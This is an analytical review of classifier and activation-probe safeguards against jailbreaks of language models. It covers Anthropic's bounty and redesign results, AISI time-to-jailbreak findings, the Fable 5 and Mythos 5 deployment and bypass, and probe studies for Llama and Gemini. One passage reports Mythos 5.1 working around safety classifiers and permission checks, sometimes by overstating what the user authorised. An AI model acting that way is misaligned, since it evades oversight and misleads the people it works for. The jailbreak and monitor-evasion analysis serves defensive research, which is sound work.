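In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people took part, logging more than 300,000 chat interactions and spending an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. The organisers judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Another had come close, but the attack needed substantial changes for some questions, and the participant had to feed in parts of the answer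 for the last one. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not count as universal under the rules.

This is the clearest result in the programme, since an outsider beat the system under fixed rules. It also shows that the earlier absence of a universal jailbreak had proved little. The organisers argue that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker isn't limited to seven days and has no obligation to report a universal jailbreak.

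### Classifiers that see the whole exchange

In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues published a redesign, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as first authors. In the original, one classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the answer. Further testing had shown that attackers could make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own.

Two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker using them would get a noticeably less competent assistant. The researchers found this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

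To fix this, the researchers replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. A euphemism that means nothing in the answer alone is easier to recognise next to the request that introduced it. They used their standard input classifier for this, without any special training. However, it was larger than the old output classifier and had to process every answer, so the safeguards used 50% more compute.

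To reduce computation, the researchers put a lighter classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the better classifier. Because the first stage never refuses an exchange itself, it can tolerate many false alarms. About 10% of the traffic reached the second stage. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this design cut computation to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

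The final version replaces the first stage with an activation probe, which adds almost no computation because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed. For example, the researchers estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

Training such a probe to work during streaming takes some care. It computes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers and turns it into a score, and one odd word can push the score up, so the researchers average it over 16 consecutive fragments. The labels cause a further problem, because each label covers a whole exchange and a harmful exchange often starts with harmless text. A probe that had to give a high score from the first word would learn to suspect innocent openings. The researchers therefore weight the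 training error at each position *t* by

*w_t* = exp(*z̄_t*/*τ*) / Σ_*s* exp(*z̄_s*/*τ*),

where *z̄_t* is the averaged score and a smaller *τ* concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Positions with low scores barely count. In a harmful exchange the harmless opening costs the probe little, while in a harmless exchange any confident alarm costs it a lot.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores:

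*z* = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier.

Combining the probe with an external classifier may reduce shared blind spots. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to the external classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second external classifier, although the researchers tuned the mixture on the same data they tested it on. They had trained all three checkers on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably comes from the probe's input.

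But this correlation is between two checkers, and the researchers do not report how the probe's misses correlate with the model's own failures to refuse. Anthropic argues in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), a summary for general readers, that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer. That may be true on average, but the jailbreaks that shifted the harm signal that Latent Guard uses are a reason not to rely on it.

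### How much better the new version is

The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The groups sent different numbers of attempts, so the counts need to be considered relative to the number of attempts.

| Design | Computing cost, with separate classifiers as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
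|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first stage, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and exchange classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The claimed 40-fold reduction in computation is correct, but the baseline is the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four designs. Against the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of 2025.

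The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, where a system scores live conversations without acting on the result. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a small sample of conversations and from classifiers with a different constitution. The researchers' rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so scientists may again face a higher refusal rate than the average.

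The robustness figures rest on very few events. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, which is the lowest rate in the table and about a quarter of the old design's. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a simple binomial calculation shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the final system about one time in seven. For the exchange classifier, it would be about one time in four. Pooling the three newer designs gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. This supports reading the whole exchange, but it doesn't establish which of the three newer designs is the most robust. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which they were not.

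Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the researchers report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, must therefore have worked on six or seven of them. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, which this attack would have done.

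The bounty programme for the preceding design, which had the low-compute first stage, also produced no attack that got answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters who were paid up to $35,000 had missed them, so the lack of a universal jailbreak for the final system may depend partly on who was looking.

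None of these tests had a condition without classifiers, unlike the 2025 experiments. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old design to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5 for the final system. The researchers don't think the change to Opus 4 matters much, because their earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine robustness. Still, some of the improvement may come from better alignment training in the newer models. On the other hand, participants in the later rounds received sample questions with the grading criteria, which made their work more efficient and so may have made the improvement look smaller.

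### How long experts need to break a system

All of this evidence comes from the company that built the classifiers. The most useful outside evidence measures how long experts need to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The first system took them about 10 minutes because a public attack worked. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, because they had to develop a new attack. The two attacks performed similarly.

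This comparison does not isolate the effect of adding a classifier, because the institute names neither system, and two systems from different times can differ in many other ways. The institute attributes the progress in this area to a combination of changes by companies: new safety training such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, extra monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks quickly.

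In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute says his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak a model on requests about biological misuse, and about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful requests. The model's general intelligence can't explain this 30-fold difference. Davies credits targeted investment by the developers, which he says can mean separate classifiers or additional training for robustness. The difference therefore can't be credited to classifiers alone, and people outside the company would need to test the same model with the classifier switched off to learn how much each contributed.

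The institute offers another reason for the gap. Some kinds of misuse resemble few legitimate requests, so a developer can block them more strictly without getting in the way of ordinary users. Biological weapons may be easier to defend against than fraud or hacking, whichever safeguard the developer uses. The 10-minute figure still suggests how quickly experts get past a leading model's general safeguards where its developer has made no special effort.

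This gap has not closed as models have become more capable. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on GPQA explained about 10% of the variation in how well it withstood attacks (R² = 0.097). Davies recalls that people once expected models to become hard to manipulate as they came to understand their situation better, but he has not yet seen evidence that better understanding is the main source of improvement. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands things that a weaker monitor does not.

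Time to break is a crude measure, as Davies himself says. It depends on one team's skill, and it can fall to minutes once somebody publishes an attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also found that basic techniques cheaply remove refusal training from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Users can also disable the classifiers around these models, so a separate classifier protects a model only while the developer controls the servers that run it.

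Within those limits, the longer times reflect real progress, but the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems with leading classifiers. A newer test suggests that domains other than biology are now getting similar attention. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's safeguards against malicious hacking requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

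## One model released under two sets of safeguards: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model to two groups of users, with different classifiers for each. Three days later the US government restricted the model because of a reported bypass. By the time it returned on 1 July, Anthropic had retrained a classifier. The case provides an unusually full record of the drawbacks of dedicated classifiers in daily use and of how fast a developer can fix a classifier.

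### Two products from one network

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both models have the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Fable 5 went to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists Fable 5's new classifiers, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Mythos 5 went, without the cybersecurity restrictions, to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software.

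Anthropic had good reason for caution. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable public model, succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

The cybersecurity safeguard follows the design Anthropic published in January, with an activation probe in front of a separate classifier. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they opt in to this fallback.

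Falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm from false alarms, because a user with an innocent question still gets a good answer. It also limits the protection from a correct flag, since an attacker can still use Opus 4.8, subject to that model's own training and safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers therefore mainly withhold whatever skill Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

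Separate classifiers also let a developer vary safeguards by customer. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. With alignment training alone, Anthropic would have needed another version of the model for them, or a model that could reliably identify vetted users.

### The order of 12 June

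The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

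Most of what is public about the bypass comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic is an interested party. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass did not give anyone a new ability.

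Anthropic trained an improved classifier for the behaviour anyway, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and Anthropic published no general miss rate. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the company does not say by how much. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong, but it does not give their results.

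On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### A classifier that blocks harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into harmless ones, ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, and clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. The classifiers block the ambiguous and harmful requests. By design, they also block requests that are probably harmless but close to the boundary. Anthropic calls this zone the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

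A simple calculation shows why a developer might want this. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *h* the harm avoided by blocking a harmful request and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when *ph* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *h*).

If *h* is 1,000 times *c*, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Fallback lowers *c*, the loss from a false alarm. If it cuts *c* to a tenth and leaves *h* unchanged, the threshold drops to about 0.01%.

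At thresholds this low, the classifier hardly needs to recognise harm. Suppose that 1 in 500 biology questions is harmful. A classifier that could recognise biology but not tell a vaccine from a weapon would give every biology question a 0.2% probability of being harmful and block them all. Its recall on harmful biology questions would be 100%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company intentionally launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. It explains that legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. The policy is defensible, but high recall from such a broad filter shows mostly that it recognises biology, so it is poor evidence that a classifier detects harm better than alignment training does.

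The cybersecurity classifier relied less on subject matter alone. On ExploitBench, a test in which the model must build exploits for known bugs in the engine behind the Chrome browser, it flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after 27 turns on average. A pure subject filter would have flagged them almost immediately. The security company 10a Labs, one of the outside testers Anthropic hired, also found that the classifiers responded to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together, and not only to risky keywords. The drawback of the delay is that the model keeps working on the exploit until the classifier flags the episode.

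A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, because many of them move the boundary only slightly and get the attacker only harmless answers that the classifier would normally block. Anthropic puts the Amazon bypass and the other jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category.

The problem is that Anthropic both sets the margin and decides afterwards whether a bypass stayed within it. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a common scale that would make these judgements easier to check. It scores a jailbreak by how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are sound.

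### What the false alarms cost

Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared with the 0.05% of traffic that the company's earlier weapons classifiers flagged. It is also an average over all users, from novelists who may never see a fallback to biologists who would have seen one in most sessions in June.

The safeguards affected independent tests unevenly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from organisations that tried to test Fable 5 and often received answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

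| Test | Share of tasks flagged | Score with Opus 4.8 filling in | Score with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% | 64.9 | not given |
| Vals Index | not given | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | at least 37.6% | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | 22.0% | not given |

The 37.6% is the difference between the two GPQA scores. It includes only the questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the true share of refusals was probably higher. In Vals AI's ranking for that test, Fable 5 placed second under one scoring method and 94th under the other. The same choice lowered its overall Vals Index score by less than a quarter of a point. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

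On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. On tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. These figures do not quite fit together, because with 35% of tasks diverted, the combined rate should be about 21%. The tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the fallback.

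Anthropic requires all traffic to models at this level to be retained for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests under this requirement.

At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests flagged as frontier AI development, without telling the user. A person whose harmless request had been flagged therefore had no reason to rephrase it or report the error. Anthropic estimated that this restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers objected within hours. The company apologised and made the restriction visible. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

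### How fast the repairs were

Anthropic had the new cybersecurity classifier ready within 18 days of the order. It had worked with the government on the report for about two weeks, so training the classifier probably took less than the full 18 days. This supports the practical argument that a developer can repair a classifier quickly without retraining the whole model. However, the models were offline for most users throughout, and part of the repair was accepting more false alarms. Nobody reports trying to fix the same problem through alignment training, so the case does not show how much time the classifier saved.

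Anthropic took about two months to make the biology classifier more precise. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the permitted uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. On 7 August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its own testing. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

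Anthropic did not publish a matching miss rate for this change either. It says it verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. But a developer could also cut fallbacks by 85% by ignoring 85% of the flags at random, and only the miss rate would distinguish that from a real improvement in precision. The new constitution makes a real improvement likely, but it is unknown how much the change reduced protection, if at all.

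It makes sense that narrowing a classifier takes longer than extending it. A developer who wants to block one more known technique needs examples of that technique and can tolerate blocking some harmless requests along with it. Allowing harmless biology requires the developer to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones across the whole field, then test the classifier on both.

Anthropic can also move the line between blocked and permitted use by changing its policy. Version 5.1, released on 1 September, allows every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. It still blocks searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes as more commonly an offensive technique. The company does not say whether the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were in source code. If they were, version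 5.1 permits part of what the June classifier was trained to block.

### What testers achieved

The UK AI Security Institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other systems, because the institute had to adapt its testing methods to long tasks.

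Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the same version, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single questions. Testing only with published jailbreaks would therefore have missed the weakness that the institute found within hours.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and could go back and try again after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards. Lack of skill does not explain the low figure, because the researchers had picked tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. This is good evidence that Fable 5's stricter system blocks more, although its wide margin accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Fallback also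 has limits, since someone who wanted one of these simple tasks done could have used Opus 4.8 from the start.

Anthropic's launch announcement reported no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, but the system card shows that this testing, about 100,000 attempts, was done on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Testers found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. The bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants had no automated access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, and both restrictions made jailbreaking harder. A contractor, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with the Fable safeguards to exploit a Firefox vulnerability after spending five days adapting an approach it had developed against an earlier version.

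Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against an updated automated attacker. Trajectory Labs tested it for roughly 74 hours with over 6,500 requests and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers got an exploit in four sessions, but a weaker model had supplied the critical parts, and Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 had contributed only material its policy permits. In a separate test, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information for two, both dual-use.

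A classifier may also have to withstand the model it guards. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The company found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no goal of its own.

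### The model without its classifiers

Since both products use the same model, running the same tests on both should isolate what the classifiers add. Anthropic rarely did this, instead measuring hacking skill mainly on Mythos 5 and resistance to attack mainly on Fable 5.

In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Fable 5 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5, without the deployment safeguards, responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them. Fable 5, with its classifiers and fallback active, responded harmlessly to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. This is unsurprising, because the classifiers don't cover most of those areas. The standing instructions Anthropic gives the model in its chat app had more effect, raising Fable 5's figure to 98.51%.

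A test of malicious coding requests is closer to what the classifiers cover. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 each of 61 such requests ten times, and it refused 90.25% of the time, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8. It completed 99.64% of requests for permitted security work, compared with 94.84% for Opus 4.8. Its refusal rate means it complied in about 60 of the 610 malicious attempts. The share of those 60 that a classifier caught would show how much protection it adds, but Anthropic left Fable 5 out of this test because blocking would have obscured how the model itself behaves.

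For version 5.1, Anthropic did publish a measure of recall, reporting that the classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in its own cybersecurity test set. This is better than no figure, but Anthropic supplied the examples, and a test in which the classifiers miss almost nothing shows little about where they fail. Without production safeguards, the same model's rate of harmless responses to general harmful requests fell to 94.67%. According to Anthropic, most of the model's shortfall against Opus 5 involved illegal substances, and the grading was deliberately strict.

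None of this establishes that the classifiers are better than alignment training, because the two operated at very different false positive rates. Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, while the launch classifiers redirected almost every biology question. A fair test would train or instruct the model to redirect biology questions just as readily, then have attackers try to bypass both safeguards. It would also test a helpful-only version of the model behind the classifiers, which the 2025 experiments did not do. Anthropic already has a helpful-only version, which it used to measure the model's biological and chemical capabilities.

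## How small and how separate a checker can be

The safeguards around Fable 5 include a separate language model, so "simple" is a questionable description of such a classifier. The word could mean that a checker has few parameters (the weights of its network) or only one job. The evidence supports giving a checker one job much more strongly than it supports making it small. A checker trained for its task can match a larger general model, but the best very small checkers depend on the large model they guard.

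### Training for the task

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that anyone can download, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI made them by further training two general models, called gpt-oss, to reason about a written policy and label text under it. An operator can therefore change what the checker blocks by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the guard models with the original gpt-oss models, gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), and Safety Reasoner, a classifier that OpenAI uses internally.

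| Model | Several policies at once, accuracy (%) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 (%) | ToxicChat, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (general) | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking (general) | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

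The first test is hard because a model gets credit for a text only if its labels under all the policies are correct. The other two columns give F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. If a classifier catches *C* harmful texts, misses *M* and raises *A* false alarms, an equivalent formula is

F1 = 2*C*/(2*C* + *M* + *A*).

A miss lowers the score as much as a false alarm does. On a set with 100 harmful texts, a classifier that catches 80 and raises 20 false alarms scores 80%, while one that catches 83 and raises 17 scores 83%. The gap between gpt-5-thinking and the guard models on the 2022 set is also about three percentage points.

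The extra training improved both general models on every test, by 11 to 14 points on the first and by about 2.5 to 4 points on the others. Size mattered much less. The 120b versions never beat their 20b counterparts by more than 3 points, and the larger guard model did no better than the smaller one on either F1 test.

The guard models' lead over gpt-5-thinking is less certain, because gpt-5-thinking scored higher on ToxicChat, with 81.0% against 79.3% for the larger guard model. OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt for that test and its internal policies for the 2022 set, so the guard models may be better at applying a detailed policy than at recognising harm in general. All three tests measure how well a model recognises harmful text, and they use texts that nobody wrote to deceive these particular models.

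OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard and may be worth the trouble for complex risks, but it gives no figures for this. The guard models are also slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content Safety Reasoner should assess, and in some cases runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

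In one OpenAI test, specialised guard models were worse than the general models they were made from at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. Armstrong and Gorman's case for a separate checker relied on a similar ability, because the checker had to follow its own instructions over anything in the text it judged. In OpenAI's test, a user tried to make the model say a phrase that the operator's instructions forbade. The general 20b model resisted 63.9% of the time, and the guard model made from it resisted 51.2%. For the 120b pair, the figures were 78.0% and 72.8%. OpenAI does not know the reason. The models were chatting rather than labelling text, so the result is only a warning sign that guard models might also follow instructions in the text they check, which would make them less separate from it.

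### Reusing the guarded model's work

A guard model has to process a whole conversation that the guarded model has already processed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much of that work a checker could share. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. The guarded model was the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models, and smaller models from the same family served as separate classifiers. These cost roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the guarded model.

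One alternative was to copy the guarded model's final layer and retrain only that copy to label prompts. Everything up to the last layer is then shared. The other was a linear probe, an activation probe that only takes a weighted sum. The simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt, and it did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because one dangerous sentence hardly shifts the average of a long prompt. A better one gives each fragment *t* a score *s_t* and keeps a running average,

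*e_t* = ½*s_t* + ½*e*_{*t*−1},

and its score for the prompt is the highest value that *e_t* reaches. A short suspicious passage is then enough to trigger it, however much harmless text surrounds the passage.

The researchers compared the detectors by their recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving the strict end of the range extra weight. The retrained layer did slightly better than the separate classifier with 25% of the model's running cost. The running-average probe fell between the classifiers with 2% and 9%, at almost no extra cost. (Anthropic keeps the details of its large model secret, so the costs it gives for its own methods are illustrative.)

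On prompts like those in its training data, the retrained layer did about as badly as much smaller separate models. It did better only on unfamiliar prompts, including those rewritten in new ways. Retraining as many as 16 layers brought no clear further gain. The researchers suspect that building on a larger model helps the detector generalise. If they are right, a small separate checker can learn the task well but still lack the general knowledge it needs when the wording changes.

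The main gap in the study is that nobody attacked these detectors directly. About 2,500 of the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts came from red-teamers and had triggered a harmful answer, but the red-teamers were attacking Claude 3.5 models protected by other classifiers. The researchers warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked. They also tested only prompts, and on only one subject. Longer training might have improved the small separate classifiers.

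The lightweight detectors worked well as a first stage in front of a full-size classifier, cutting computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. In some settings the pair did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two make different errors, so the first stage removes some of the second stage's false alarms. An attacker can exploit this arrangement, because a prompt that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong one.

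Saglam and colleagues used an even smaller checker and also compared it with the guarded model's own refusals. Their checker is a probe with 13.9 million parameters, nearly 600 times fewer than Llama Guard 3, and its input is the final layer of Llama 3.1-8B, the model it guards. On plainly worded prompts, the probe flagged all 1,000 harmful ones and none of the 1,000 harmless ones. Llama itself refused 48 of the harmless prompts, many of which involved fictional characters, such as a request for SpongeBob SquarePants's Facebook password.

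The probe did worse on jailbreak-style prompts, missing 163 of 2,000 harmful ones (8%) and flagging 55 of 210 harmless ones (26%). Llama, relying on its own training, refused the fewest of those harmless prompts but also let many more of the harmful ones through. Overall, the researchers report that the probe cut harmful responses by more than half.

The comparison with Llama Guard 3 is somewhat unfair. The probe was trained on WildJailbreak, a collection of about 260,000 prompts written by language models, and most of the test prompts came from the same collection. Llama Guard 3 was not trained on it for this experiment. The perfect score on the plain prompts may be partly due to the regularity of machine-written text. The probe's parameter count is also misleading, because the probe can be that small only if a network with eight billion parameters processes the prompt first.

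### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a more demanding test from Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look a lot like ordinary security work. They compared these probes with three Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. In the table, the "windowed probe" is the one they selected for further experiments, and all figures are percentages.

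| Checker | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten by another model missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Windowed probe | 0.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
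| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

The weighted error combines these results with some others. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because real attacks are rare. A checker can therefore miss a third of the rewritten attacks and still have a weighted error of about 2%.

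In places, the paper describes its probes as better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This overstates their accuracy, since Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than every probe in the full results. Elsewhere the paper calls the performance comparable, which is fairer given the wide margins of error, and even roughly matching Flash at that cost is impressive.

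The windowed probe and Flash also fail on different kinds of attack, even though the probe's input comes from Flash. The probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but twice as many rewritten attacks. Their different false positive rates may explain some of the difference, but a stricter threshold can't explain all of it, because each did better on one kind of attack.

The very long prompts contain up to about a million fragments of text. Averaged over that much material, a short request disappears, which is why the simple probe missed 99% of these attacks. The windowed probe averages over only ten fragments at a time. If *v_j* is the score of fragment *j* and *α_j* the weight that the probe has learned to give it, the window ending at *t* scores

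*v̄_t* = Σ *α_j v_j* / Σ *α_j*,

where the sums run over the last ten fragments, and the highest window decides the result. Using the single highest fragment instead finds nearly every hidden attack. But a long prompt contains many fragments that could score highly by accident, and one probe of that type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers could also have trained a probe on long prompts directly, and this worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

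Their best results came from combining the two kinds of checker. The probe decides the clear cases and refers the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. This gave a lower error than either alone at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, although the margins of error again overlap. Google has since drawn on this work to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

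### When the guarded model outgrows its checker

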